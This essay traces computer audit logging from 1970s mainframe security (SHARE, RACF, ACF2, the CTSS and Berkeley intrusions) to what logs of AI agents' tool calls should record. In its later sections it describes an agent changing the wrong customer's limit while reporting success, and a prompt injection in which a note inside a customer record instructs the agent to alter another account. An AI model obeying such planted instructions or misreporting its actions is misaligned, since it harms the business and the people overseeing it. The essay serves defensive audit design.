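MIT and the System Development Corporation had written new operating systems, but SHARE's members could not afford to replace their large collections of programs that ran on IBM's. So in December 1973 their security project sent IBM five requirements for additions to the existing system. Schrager explained the requirements in two 1974 papers, which Williams and Schrager reprint.

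SHARE's first requirement was that batch jobs, TSO and database systems such as IMS all call one routine to identify users, so that a person had the same identifier everywhere. Each had its own way of identifying users, and some had none. With a single identifier, a stolen password could then show up in the log as one user active at two terminals at once, or at two distant places within a few minutes. The routine would also record how thoroughly it had checked the person, from a password alone up to a badge reader operated by a guard, so that later decisions could take that into account.

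A central service would also make the decisions about access. Any program, whether IBM's or the customer's, would query it to check whether a given user could have a given resource. The service would return yes or no, perhaps with an error message or a limit on quantity, and the program would carry out the decision. A resource could be a dataset or a type of transaction, which a person might be allowed to enter only from certain terminals at certain hours. Schrager argued that if every program made its own decisions, the rules would contradict one another and no auditor could establish their combined effect.

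A centre might create and delete datasets all day, so SHARE wanted rules that covered groups of them by name. A rule for SYS1.\* would apply to every dataset whose name began with SYS1, including any created later, so nobody would have to update the central list each time someone created or deleted one.

Two of SHARE's requirements covered what happened after a decision. One was a common journaling service that any program could call, with records that nobody could alter. The other was a standard routine for responding to violations. After several wrong passwords, most systems only disconnected the line, but Schrager wanted the system to suspend the identifier until security staff had investigated.

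The last requirement was that users could reach a given dataset only through its designated interface program. Otherwise, a person with permission to update the customer dataset could write their own program to do so and bypass any checks and journaling in the official one. Anderson's customer had this problem with programmers who could reach database files directly.

A designated interface program could also make a much better record than SMF. The operating system handles blocks of data and has no information about which ones contain credit limits. To be sure of capturing a change to customer 2271's limit, it would have to journal every change to every block. The interface program can interpret the fields, so it can record only the customer number, the old limit and the new one. It can also reject an update that makes no sense.

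This was why SHARE did not ask the operating system for the control over individual records and fields that Gotlieb and Hume had wanted. Schrager objected that more decisions meant more overhead, and that some rules involved several fields at once, such as permission to change one figure only if another changed with it. He preferred to control whole transactions, but conceded that this shifted responsibility from IBM to the customer, because only the customer knew what a transaction was supposed to do.

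### RACF, ACF2 and the files nobody listed

When IBM released RACF in 1976, members of Schrager's project at first regarded it as a victory. Williams and Schrager write that he then found it met very few of the requirements. Among other features, it lacked rules for groups of datasets and protection by default, which denies access to a dataset until someone grants it. He learned that IBM's developers had considered some of the requirements impossible.

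IBM had some excuse on the second point. Schrager's 1974 papers contain an explicit request for group rules, but no explicit statement that a dataset without a rule should be closed. The closest statement is that new datasets should automatically get the protection of their group.

Schrager then wrote his own system at Chicago Circle to show that the requirements could be met. The university declined to back a commercial version, but London Life, a Canadian insurance company, paid for one. Schrager and two colleagues sold it as ACF2 through their company, SKK.

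The products differed most in how they treated a dataset that nobody had listed for protection. With RACF, a security administrator specified which resources to protect. IBM's *Resource Access Control Facility (RACF) General Information Manual* (1985) says that a security product should record accesses to protected resources. An unlisted dataset would thus have escaped the check and probably RACF's log as well, although SMF could still write its type 14 and 15 records. ACF2 protected data by default and, according to the *Access Control Facility Auditor's Guide* (1985), shared it only when the owner or a security officer took explicit action. SKK's *Access Control Facility Overview* (1985) claimed that no other available product had this feature.

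Suppose a payroll clerk copies the salary dataset and tells nobody. Under the first version of RACF, other users could read the copy until an administrator heard about it and added it to the list. Under ACF2, they could not read it, and a colleague with a good reason to do so would have to ask for access. Saltzer's argument about mistakes therefore applies to a company with thousands of datasets.

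The best-known evidence that the default mattered in practice comes from General Motors. Schrager told Williams that the Delco division had used RACF for 18 months and protected only 3% of its data. The Pontiac division installed ACF2 and reached 100% within three months, and the Assembly division took even less time. General Motors' auditors wanted the divisions to justify how much of their data they were protecting, and wrote to every division to require one product or the other. By then, Schrager said, Delco had used RACF for almost two years and was protecting 4% of its data.

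All these figures come from the man who wrote ACF2 and profited from its sale. He told much the same story in TechChannel's *Barry Schrager Looks at the State of Mainframes*, so that article doesn't independently confirm them. He also said there that General Motors had originally wanted to use ACF2 to push IBM into fixing RACF, so the auditors may also have had a reason to make the difference between the two products look large.

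Even if the numbers are exact, they measure different things. Delco's 3% is the share of its data that somebody had listed for protection. Pontiac's 100% follows largely from the design of ACF2, which counted every dataset as protected unless a rule opened it. That figure does not measure how many people the rules let in, and a careless rule can open a dataset to the whole company. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a list of things to protect may stay almost empty for years if nothing forces people to fill it in.

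IBM eventually added both missing features to RACF. The first was "generic profiles", which cover groups of datasets with similar names. The second was a "protect-all option" for datasets, introduced in the 1985 release, which was off unless a centre turned it on.

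## What happened when users could change the records kept on them?

In the 1960s a graduate student at MIT repeatedly reset his recorded machine time to zero, and in 1986 an intruder at a California laboratory tried to edit its accounts. In both cases, staff noticed through a record that the culprit had overlooked or could not reach. Security specialists of the 1970s and 1980s came to think that logs needed protection from the people who ran the computer as well as from its users. They proposed keeping logs on write-once equipment and dividing control of them among several people.

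### Free machine time at MIT

Allan Scherr, the CTSS user who altered his recorded usage, was writing a doctoral thesis on the performance of time-sharing systems. The thesis, *An Analysis of Time-Shared Computer Systems* (1965), draws on measurements of about 80,000 commands. CTSS then had some 250 users, and the busiest used several hours of machine time a month. Scherr's detailed simulations of the system took many hours to run, but his allotment was about four hours a semester.

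Scherr described his solution in a note for Walden and Van Vleck's history. The hardware kept users' programs out of the CTSS supervisor, but his measurement code was already inside it because he needed it there to collect his data. The same work gave him access to listings of the operating system. He learned from them that CTSS also loaded a user's running total of machine time whenever that user's program got its turn on the processor. At the end of the turn, CTSS updated the total and moved it out again.

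Scherr added an instruction to his measurement code that let him reset his recorded time to zero while it was in memory. He would use nearly four hours, clear the record and start again. CTSS counted his time correctly but kept the record where his code could overwrite it.

This lasted until a member of staff, probably Robert Daley, told Scherr that they would remove his code, since he had finished measuring and they needed the memory it occupied. They also withdrew his permission to change the operating system. To get back in, Scherr needed a system programmer's password. CTSS kept all the passwords in one file, and anyone could request a printout of a file by handing in a punched card giving the account number and the file's name. Late one Friday night, Scherr handed in a card for the password file. Early the next morning he took the printout from the filing cabinet and went back to what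 he called his "larceny of machine time".

He also tried to "spread the risk". In return for immunity, he gave the passwords to J. C. R. Licklider, who had funded MIT's time-sharing research through ARPA. Then he told Don Carroll and Peter Denning, two colleagues who were running their own simulations, how to get more time.

A printer in the machine room exposed the scheme by printing the identity of everybody who logged in. One night Daley saw a login by someone he knew was not there. Scherr thinks the person at the terminal was Carroll. Daley almost caught him, and then found that somebody had added an instruction to a fragment of Scherr's measurement code that the staff had failed to remove. Daley could not work out what the instruction was for, and Scherr did not help him.

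The printer recorded far less than the accounts did, but it printed each login in front of the staff, and nobody could alter the printout by changing the computer's memory. Daley still needed the luck of being in the room and knowing that the user was somewhere else. The printout also did not show what the visitor had done. A control total of the kind Price Waterhouse recommended might have worked better. If somebody had separately measured the time the machine spent on users' work, the total time charged to users would have fallen nearly four hours short of that measurement each time Scherr cleared his figure.

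Scherr dates the removal of his code to the spring of 1962, which cannot be right. MIT had only just begun to replace the machine on which it first demonstrated CTSS, and did not offer the service to users until the summer of 1963. Denning arrived in 1964. According to his thesis, Scherr took his measurements between December 29, 1964 and February 4, 1965, so the staff could hardly have told him in 1962 that he had finished. The spring of 1965 fits better, because he completed his simulations that May, but he may have merged events from different years. He wrote the note in 2011, and Denning's recollections in the same volume do not mention the scheme. Still, Scherr had little reason to invent it. At a 25th anniversary gathering, he had already confessed in person to Robert Fano, the former director of MIT's time-sharing project, who assured him that he would keep his doctorate.

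### An unbalanced account in Berkeley

Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California tracked computer use with an accounting program that its staff had written. In August 1986 the program could not balance its books. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) explains that somebody had created an account without a billing address. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* put the error at 75 cents, presumably the cost of computer time that the program could not charge to anybody. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer then working at the laboratory, was curious because the error was so small. He told the newspaper that he would have thought nothing of a $1,000 error.

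The staff deleted the account, but then noticed someone acting as a system manager and trying to modify the accounting records. Anyone with a system manager's privileges could switch off the computer's own logs, so Stoll's team attached printers and recorders to all the incoming lines. Everything the intruder typed had to travel along one of these lines, so the printer received a copy whatever he did to the computer afterwards.

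The intruder returned within a few days, and the printouts showed how he had obtained his privileges. A popular text editor, Gnu-Emacs, included a mail feature that ran with a system manager's powers and would move a file anywhere, even into the area reserved for the system. He used it to disguise his script as a utility that the system ran periodically. The next time the system ran the utility, the script made him a system manager.

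Stoll could have put a monitor inside the operating system instead, but he argued that it would have slowed the computer down and, because it needed high privileges, might have opened new security holes. The intruder could also have seen it, and he was looking for signs of surveillance. He checked who was logged on, quickly disconnected if he found a system manager there, and searched the staff's e-mail for mentions of himself. The team therefore discussed him by telephone and planted a few false e-mails to reassure him.

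The intruder disabled accounting and audit trails on other computers whenever he could. He did this at the University of Bremen in Germany, then used its connections to reach computers around the world. But he could not edit the records of the companies that carried his traffic. He had for a time dialled out through the modems of a defence contractor in Virginia, whose telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls across the United States. The bills showed that his attacks had begun many months before Berkeley noticed him. The telephone company had kept these records only to charge for calls, but they were one of the better logs in the case.

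Over ten months the team watched the intruder attack about 450 computers and get into more than 30. To keep him connected long enough for a trace, they created fake files about military research, which he spent over an hour reading. In March 1989 a West German official announced the arrest of three hackers and accused them of selling military passwords and codes to the Soviet Union.

The accounting program detected the intrusion only because someone had carelessly set up the new account without a plausible billing address. With one, the books would have balanced. The printers did not depend on such a mistake, and they recorded nearly all of the sessions on the lines they covered. They could not cover every line, and Stoll had to infer that the intruder was entering some sites by other routes.

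### Anderson's three kinds of insider

In its 1980 study, James P. Anderson Co. had already explained why a log inside the computer was of little use against such a person. Anderson divided internal threats into three classes by how hard they would be to find in an audit trail.

A masquerader uses somebody else's identity. The masquerader may be an outsider who has got past the login or an employee with a colleague's password. Anderson hoped to catch such people by comparing each day's logins with the real user's normal hours.

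Legitimate users who misuse their access may create no extra activity to notice, since they log in at the usual times under their own names. Anderson thought that an audit trail should reveal someone who copied large numbers of records or used too much computer time, but he did not expect it to reveal someone who took two records too many or printed Snoopy calendars.

A clandestine user has supervisor control of the machine or can seize it. On most computers the operating system wrote the audit trail, and anyone with supervisor control could change the operating system. They could work at a level below the one where it collected audit data, or alter it for a few minutes so that it recorded nothing about them and then restore it. The log would be missing some entries, but none would be false, and those that remained might look normal to a reviewer. Anderson called this person "the little man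 who isn't there" and wrote that someone who had taken control in this way "is not capable of being audited". He made an exception for clandestine users who also did something under an ordinary user's name, because they would leave the same traces as a masquerader.

Scherr's code at MIT ran with the supervisor's powers, and the accounts showed no sign of the hours he had erased. Daley became suspicious only when somebody logged in under another person's name, which is roughly how the scheme came to light. The Berkeley intruder was a masquerader while he used stolen accounts and could become a clandestine user once he had a system manager's privileges.

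### Watching from outside

Anderson suggested three defences. One was to compare the operating system with a reference copy. The comparison had to be continuous because an intruder might change the system only briefly. Glaser's 1967 paper, *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system*, had set out a similar aim. Every module of Multics was to carry proper identification, so that staff could determine at any time whether the running system was the intended one.

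A comparison of this kind can reveal tampering without revealing its purpose. Daley found an instruction that did not belong in CTSS but did not discover that it erased machine time. The comparison program also needs protection, because a person with supervisor control can alter it if it runs on the same computer.

Anderson's ideal was a separate audit trail for each major component of the machine, preferably written by a small computer attached to that component. He took the idea from networks, where an intruder passes through several computers and each may keep its own records. To suppress all those records, the intruder would have to take over every computer between the entry point and the target, and perhaps those on the way back.

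The Berkeley case supports this argument, since the intruder could disable accounting in Bremen but could not remove calls from an American telephone bill. It also supports Anderson's warning that separate trails make more work for whoever has to combine them. The clocks used for Berkeley's accounting files had drifted by several minutes, and the clock used for its record of network connections was several hours out. Clocks that disagree by hours make it slow to match a login in one log to a connection in another. Nobody knew the format of the network file, either.

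Finally, Anderson considered measuring from outside whether the processor, memory and disks were busy or idle. Suppose such a meter shows the processor busy for seven hours, while the operating system's records account for six and a half. The other half hour could be the work of an invisible user or ordinary overhead. The meter would not identify the program or the files it used. Anderson rated the chance of detecting anything this way as "a very weak possibly".

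Stoll's printers were also outside the machine, but they recorded what the intruder typed, which is much better evidence than a busy processor. This worked only because he had to type his commands over a wire. A program already installed in the supervisor, like Scherr's, could have cleared an account without sending anything over that wire.

### Storage that nobody could rewrite

SHARE had asked for a journal that nobody could alter. In the 1974 papers that Williams and Schrager reprint, Schrager suggested that this might take special hardware. One possibility was a "write once" tape, which nobody could record over. Another was a tape drive whose controller held the data waiting to be written, so that none would be lost if the computer failed.

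Brown (1987) took up the same idea in *Guidelines for Audit Log Mechanisms in Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the US government's National Computer Security Center. Brown pointed out that security software protects a log kept on an ordinary disk, but one of the log's main uses is to find out whether somebody has defeated that software. An intruder who has done so can rewrite the log to hide the intrusion. Brown therefore recommended off-line storage or hardware protection, especially for systems with weaker security.

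He suggested that a centre send the log to a tape drive with its reading part disabled, or to an optical disk writer that had no reader. Staff would carry the full tape or disk to a different machine, perhaps a microcomputer used only for auditing, and read it there. The National Computer Security Center explained in its 1987 guide that it helped to prevent reading as well as rewriting, because attackers who cannot read the log cannot find the entries they want to change. This arrangement caused delay, and to reduce it the Center suggested giving the administrator a copy of each record as it went to the device.

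Entries were still vulnerable before they reached the tape. The system collected them in a buffer, an area of memory, and wrote them out in batches. Brown expected an intruder who had just opened a forbidden file to target the buffer immediately, while it still contained the evidence. He proposed keeping a running checksum of the buffer. If the checksum was wrong, the system would mark that batch as suspect and list everyone using the machine at the time. He thought an intruder was unlikely to correct the checksum too, although someone with full control of the machine might be able to, as with Gotlieb and Hume's stored total.

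The Center acknowledged that an attacker could add misleading records to write-once storage even if they could not alter the earlier ones. Brown recommended that the system immediately print a warning on the operator's console when anyone tried to tamper with the security software. If the attempt succeeded and the attacker then took over the log, the first warning would still be on paper. The login printer had given MIT much the same protection by accident.

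A tape that nobody can erase still fills up, and the designers had to decide what the computer should do when that happened. It could stop, but the Center warned that attackers could then shut down the service by filling the log. It could carry on without recording, which Brown considered particularly dangerous because it would show any intruder that no records were being kept. He accepted this only for times when the machine held nothing sensitive. The computer could also store the records temporarily on the main disk, where they would again depend on the security software.

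All this equipment protected log entries only after they arrived. Where a log was written therefore determined who could alter its existing entries. Whoever controlled the recording program still decided what was logged next, and the equipment could not restore an entry that the program had never sent.

### Who could switch the log off?

As Weissman described ADEPT-50, auditing could begin only when the system started, but the security officer could stop it at any time from a designated terminal. The log recorded when auditing stopped, so a later reader would know the record was incomplete, but not what the officer or anyone else had done during the gap.

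To prevent this, SHARE's members agreed that the security system should run continuously and that no "authorized user" should be able to turn it on or off. Schrager's reason was that application programmers, systems programmers and the security staff who maintained the violation routines all had an opportunity to subvert the system.

SHARE also wanted the journaling service to be "installation replaceable", meaning that a centre could easily modify IBM's routine in its source language. This worked against the previous demand, because a systems programmer who had no switch for turning off the journal might have rewritten the routine instead. Schrager's safeguards of strict standards and a detailed journal of every change to the operating system would have made such a rewrite easier to trace, unless the same programmer also controlled the journal of changes.

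Glaser had set a more exact standard in 1967 for a log of who observed users, specifying how many conspirators it should withstand. He wrote that Multics could include a special function for observing a user who had violated the system. Each use would leave a record of the observer, the person observed and the date, and it would be "extremely difficult for one or two individuals to destroy it without being observed". He presented the function as something the designers could add, and did not explain how Multics would protect the record.

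The National Computer Security Center wanted someone other than the administrator to run the audit, because otherwise security would depend entirely on one unaccountable person. A dishonest administrator could switch off the recording and corrupt files for their own benefit, or enter the system posing as another user. Its guide advised employers to check the background of anyone they appointed and to watch for unexplained changes in how that person worked.

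Its advice was somewhat inconsistent. It said that administrators should not be able to exclude themselves from the audit, but it allowed systems in which they could avoid it by choosing to record no events for anyone, although it did not recommend this.

The guide's most specific safeguard was to let one person switch the audit off and only a different person switch it back on. Someone acting alone could still switch it off and tamper with the system, but couldn't switch it back on to hide this, so a colleague could find it off. Two people working together could still do both, so the safeguard fell short of what Glaser had asked for twenty years earlier.

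## What should a record of an AI agent's tool and data use contain?

A record of an agent's work should identify the agent and the person it acted for, the instruction that started the task, the data it read or changed, and the cost. IBM's mainframe log had fields for most of this but none for the instruction. An agent's record needs one because nobody sets the agent's steps in advance. No single part of an agent system can supply the whole record, and several current formats have no required field for the person the agent acted for.

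### From the job card to the tool call

Ortiz, who works for the wholesaler, asks the agent to change customer 2217's credit limit to 5,000, but the agent changes customer 2271's instead. The table matches the fields in IBM's 1973 records to the fields that a log entry for this tool call would need.

| Mainframe field | Agent field | Entry for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer's name | Person the agent acts for | Ortiz |
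| None | Agent, its version and its model | credit-agent 2.1, with the model's full name |
| Account number | Budget to charge | Sales office |
| Job name and reading time | Task number | 8812 |
| Job step | Tool call number | 8812-2 |
| Program name | Tool name and version | set_credit_limit 1.4 |
| Dataset name | File, or database table, row and field | customers, 2271, credit_limit |
| Read or update (type 14 or 15) | Action, with the values before and after | Change from 20,000 to 5,000 |
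| Input and output operations | Rows or bytes | 1 row |
| Processor time | Model text and money | 2,100 tokens, $0.007 |
| How the job ended | Outcome, including refusals | Success |
| None | Instruction | Change customer 2217's limit to 5,000 |
| None | Permission in force | Ortiz may change limits up to 10,000 |

The harness should copy Ortiz's identity from the company's login system, because a name that the agent supplies is no better evidence than the one on a job card. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied also respond to timers and to automatic messages from other software. When one of these starts a task, the entry should identify the trigger and the person who set it up.

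A mainframe job had a clear end, but an agent's work may not. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that manages stock for days or weeks while its permissions change. One task number for the whole period would be of little use to an investigator, so each new instruction or trigger should start a new one.

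An investigator could use a program's name to work out roughly what a job step had done, but an agent's name is much less informative. OpenClaw and similar agents can install "skills", which are written descriptions of how to do something, or modify their own code. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls, depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. The log therefore has to contain the calls themselves. It should also identify the exact instructions and software the agent had at the time, because a version number may not change when the agent edits its own files.

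The closest equivalent of processor time is the number of tokens, pieces of text often shorter than a word, that the model reads and generates. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft format for monitoring data, has separate counts for input, output and input that the model's provider has stored from earlier calls. Providers often charge different prices for these, so a single total may not be enough to check a bill. Token counts vary between runs more than processor time did, because the agent may take different steps each time.

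*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes five values for the outcome field: success, failure, timeout, denied, and escalated, meaning the agent passed the matter to a person or a more senior agent. A "denied" entry would preserve the kind of refusal that SMF lost when a centre's own routine cancelled a job at the card reader. Sharif defines success as an action that "completed as intended". However, the software that fills in the field can usually check only that the tool returned no error, so it would record the change to customer 2271 as a success.

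*AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends also recording the agent's "decision rationale". This can help an investigator, but the model generates the rationale just as it generates its closing sentence to Ortiz, and either may be wrong. Ortiz's instruction is better evidence of the task's purpose. The log should keep the instruction and the rationale in separate fields so that nobody confuses them.

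An agent's permissions can change, so the record needs separate entries for them. Kuehlewind and Birkholz would record these changes, as ADEPT-50's audit trail did, with an entry whenever someone grants, narrows or revokes a permission, or when it expires. An auditor could then work out which permissions the agent had at the time of a mistake.

They also want the log to include people's approvals and refusals. But an approval may be weak evidence. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that agents that ask too often condition people to click "allow" without thinking. If the entry included the text Ortiz saw and how long Ortiz took to respond, a reviewer would have some basis for judging whether Ortiz had considered the request.

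Even a complete entry for one call would not expose the mistake without the entries around it. The whole task might look like this:

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Harness | Ortiz asks credit-agent to change customer 2217's limit to 5,000. Task 8812 starts. |
| 10:14:05 | Gateway | Call 8812-1: get_customer, number 2217. Allowed. |
| 10:14:05 | Database | credit-agent, for Ortiz, reads row 2217. Limit: 50,000. |
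| 10:14:09 | Gateway | Call 8812-2: set_credit_limit, number 2271, limit 5,000. Allowed. |
| 10:14:09 | Database | credit-agent, for Ortiz, changes row 2271. Limit before: 20,000. After: 5,000. |
| 10:14:12 | Harness | Agent reports that customer 2217's limit is now 5,000. Task ends: 6,400 tokens, $0.02. |

The instruction and the agent's report both refer to customer 2217, but the second tool call and the database entry refer to 2271. The database entry also contains the 20,000 figure that somebody now has to restore.

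### Five places to record what an agent does

The entries above come from three places. The model's transcript and the operating system could supply others.

| Place | What it can record | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's transcript | Instruction, tool calls, results, the model's intermediate text | Anything a tool did but left out of its result |
| Harness | The same, with times, identities, token counts and errors | What happened inside each tool |
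| Gateway | Each call that passes through it, and whether it allowed the call | Calls that take another route, files that a command opens |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The instruction, the person, rows in a remote database |
| Outside service | Rows read or changed, old and new values, account used | The instruction, the agent's work elsewhere |

The transcript is the list of messages that the harness sends to the model to give it what it needs for the next step. Some harnesses shorten or summarise this list when it grows too long for the model, so the final version may not be a full history of the task. A log should therefore copy each message as it arrives.

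The harness can best connect an action with an instruction, because it handles both, and the outside service can best record the effect. SHARE wanted journals from a designated interface program for much the same reason. AWS recommends combining the agent's own log with one from CloudTrail, which records requests to AWS cloud systems.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz extend this by having the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own behaviour. The service's records should show the request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". If the agent's log had 2217 where the database's had 2271, the disagreement would be evidence that something was wrong.

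All the records of a request would share an identifier sent with it. An investigator could use the identifier to match the records even if the systems' clocks disagreed, as they did at Berkeley. This works only if the outside service accepts and stores the identifier. The wholesaler can arrange that for its own database, but it may not be able to get a bank or a delivery company to do the same.

### What one shell command leaves out

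Many agents have a shell, a tool that runs typed commands and can touch thousands of files in a single call. If Ortiz asks which files mention customer 2217, the agent might run this:

```
grep -Rl 2217 /srv/customers
```

The command searches every file in the customers folder and prints the names of those that contain "2217". The letter R makes it search subfolders too and follow links, which are shortcuts to files or folders elsewhere. If the folder holds 1,200 files and a link to the payroll folder, which holds another 300, the command opens all 1,500.

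If only three customer files contain the number, the tool-call log will have the command and those three file names, with no reference to payroll. An investigator could not reliably find out what the command had opened by running it again a month later, because somebody might have moved the files or deleted the link by then.

The operating system can fill this gap. Linux, for example, can record each time a program opens a file, if an administrator has set it up to. The log would show that a program called grep, running under a particular account, had opened 1,500 files, including the 300 payroll files. It might also contain the command, but not the reason for it. The number 2217 could refer to a customer, an employee or a salary, and the log would contain the same entries if somebody had used the agent to search the payroll on purpose.

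The harness can connect the two logs by recording the process number that the operating system assigned to the command. An investigator could then trace an opened payroll file back to grep, then to the tool call, and then to Ortiz's question. The operating system also records which process started which, so the trace usually still works if the command runs other programs.

For the change to the credit limit, however, the operating system's log would add almost nothing. On the agent's machine it would show a network connection to the database, and on the database's machine it would show the database program writing to its own files, as it does routinely. A company whose agents only use a database therefore needs the database's log much more than the operating system's, but a company that gives its agents a shell needs both.

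### Shared accounts and chains of agents

These logs cannot show which agent took an action if several agents share an account. For example, if all the wholesaler's agents connect to the database as "credit_app", the database log will show that credit_app changed row 2271, but any of the agents could have made the change.

According to NIST, people commonly share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own accounts. An entry under Ortiz's name would then be the same whether Ortiz or the agent made the change. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. Existing standards can support this inside a company. Identifying agents is harder for a public website, which may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the agent logs in with that person's password.

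SHARE asked IBM for one identifier per person across all systems. A log entry for an agent's action needs at least two identifiers, one for the agent and one for the person, and more if the agent passes part of the work to another agent. Ortiz's agent, credit-agent, might start a second agent to find the customer and a third to change the limit. The database entry should then show that the third agent made the change, that credit-agent started it, and that both were working for Ortiz.

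Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a "delegation record" for each delegation of authority, showing who gave it to whom, what it covered and any limits on its use. Each delegation adds to the chain, and no participant may remove or reorder the earlier names. Sharif's version identifies the agent receiving authority and rates how thoroughly its identity has been verified, from L0 (no verification) to L4. It has optional fields for constraints and a time limit.

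Some of these agents exist for only a few seconds. Sharif recommends an identifier that survives restarts. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether some identity information should last only as long as a task. The log can include both a permanent identifier for the agent and a temporary one for each run. A reviewer could use the first to find every task a faulty agent had carried out, and the second to tell apart two copies running at once.

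The person's identity matters even when the agent has valid credentials. Ortiz might have permission to view credit limits but not to change them, while the agent's account can do both. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own wide powers on behalf of someone who does not have them. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that the system should check every tool call against the authority of the person behind it. If Ortiz changes a limit through the agent, the change looks legitimate in a log that records only the agent's account. A reviewer can find the violation if the entry also names Ortiz.

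They also distinguish the path of authority from the path of information. For example, the notes in customer 2217's record might include an instruction to lower customer 2271's limit as well. If the agent complies, authority still passes properly from Ortiz through the agent to the database, but the idea came from whoever wrote the note. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

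An investigator would need a list of everything the model had read before a tool call and where each item came from. The list cannot prove which item led to the call, so the investigator could begin by treating every item as a possible cause, much as ADEPT-50 did when it classified new files. This would mean examining some harmless material too.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented systems could reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let them contest it afterwards. The review covered only publications, so companies may have better systems that they have not described.

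### Formats that companies may choose to follow

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for data about running software, so that products from different suppliers can read one another's records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers individual tool calls. A span is the record of one operation from start to finish, and the span for a tool call has fields for the tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call, and any error. The tool's arguments and results are included only if a developer chooses to add them.

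For the mistaken change, a record without those optional fields would show that set_credit_limit had run without an error, but not which customer's limit had changed. SMF had the same gap because it never had access to the customer number, whereas a harness has the number and leaves it out. OpenTelemetry leaves out content by default because of privacy, regulation and the cost of storage.

The agent format identifies the agent and the conversation, but not the person the agent acts for. AWS lists seven fields (timestamp, trace, agent, session, type of operation, rationale and outcome), and none of them identifies that person either. Companies can add a field for this, but they have to notice that they need it.

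OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are also unfinished. They now have their own repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that, as of August 21, the conventions were still marked "Development" and had no official release.

Sharif's proposal and the one by Kuehlewind and Birkholz are both Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF has adopted neither. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them. The first version of Sharif's draft expired on September 29, 2026, and the other draft expired on November 19.

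Sharif defines an exact file format in which every record must have 11 fields. Two of them link the record to the one before it so that a reader can detect changes, but none identifies the user. An optional field can identify a person who overrode the agent, preferably by role or pseudonym, but it would not cover Ortiz, who only gave an instruction. A company could therefore follow the format exactly and still have no record of whom its agents were working for.

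Kuehlewind and Birkholz do require that information. The shared context sent with each request identifies both the agent and the person or organisation it acts for. But their draft describes an architecture and leaves much of the detail to later specifications, so a programmer could not build a compatible system from it alone.

Booth and colleagues' draft comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) and consists largely of questions. These include how agents can log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to connect an agent's action to a person's authorisation. The planned project covers agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

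The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE offers a summary of the comments and invites more on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence". It intends to eventually publish a practical guide with working examples. Like the drafts and OpenTelemetry's conventions, the guide would cover agents explicitly but would not require any company to keep a log.

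### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties that depend on what a system is for. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may change the period.

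These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices. Sharif's draft gives the old date of August 2, 2026.

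The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent is high-risk if its intended use is high-risk. The wholesaler's agent enters a figure that an employee has chosen, so the rules for high-risk systems probably wouldn't apply to it. They would generally apply to an agent that assessed whether individual people were creditworthy. If the wholesaler used such an agent, it would be a deployer and the agent's supplier would be a provider, and each would have to keep the logs it controlled.

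The Act also gives little guidance on what an entry should contain. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 states the purposes logs must serve but does not list the fields they must contain.

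Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require a company to use Sharif's log format or any other particular format. Sharif writes that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but that requirement was in the European Commission's 2021 proposal and is not in Article 12 of the final Act.

### How large would the log be?

The size depends mostly on whether the log includes the text that passes between the model and its tools. As an illustration, take an office where 200 employees each give an agent 20 tasks a day, and each task needs 15 tool calls. That makes 4,000 tasks and 60,000 calls a day. The estimate below makes four further assumptions:

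- An entry without content takes 1 kilobyte (KB), and each call needs one entry for the request and one for the result.
- The message list starts at 20 KB, and each call and its result add 9 KB.
- One call in ten is a shell command that opens 500 files.
- The operating system uses 1 KB to record each opening.

| What the log contains | Per task | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Entries without content | 30 KB | 120 MB |
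| Each message, stored once | 155 KB | 620 MB |
| The whole message list, at every request to the model | 1,400 KB | 5.6 GB |
| Every file that shell commands open | 750 KB | 3 GB |

The 1,400 KB figure is so large because the harness sends the whole list back to the model after every tool call. A task with 15 calls needs 16 requests to the model, and a log that copies each request stores the standing instructions 16 times:

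(16 × 20) + 9 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 15) = 320 + 1,080 = 1,400 KB

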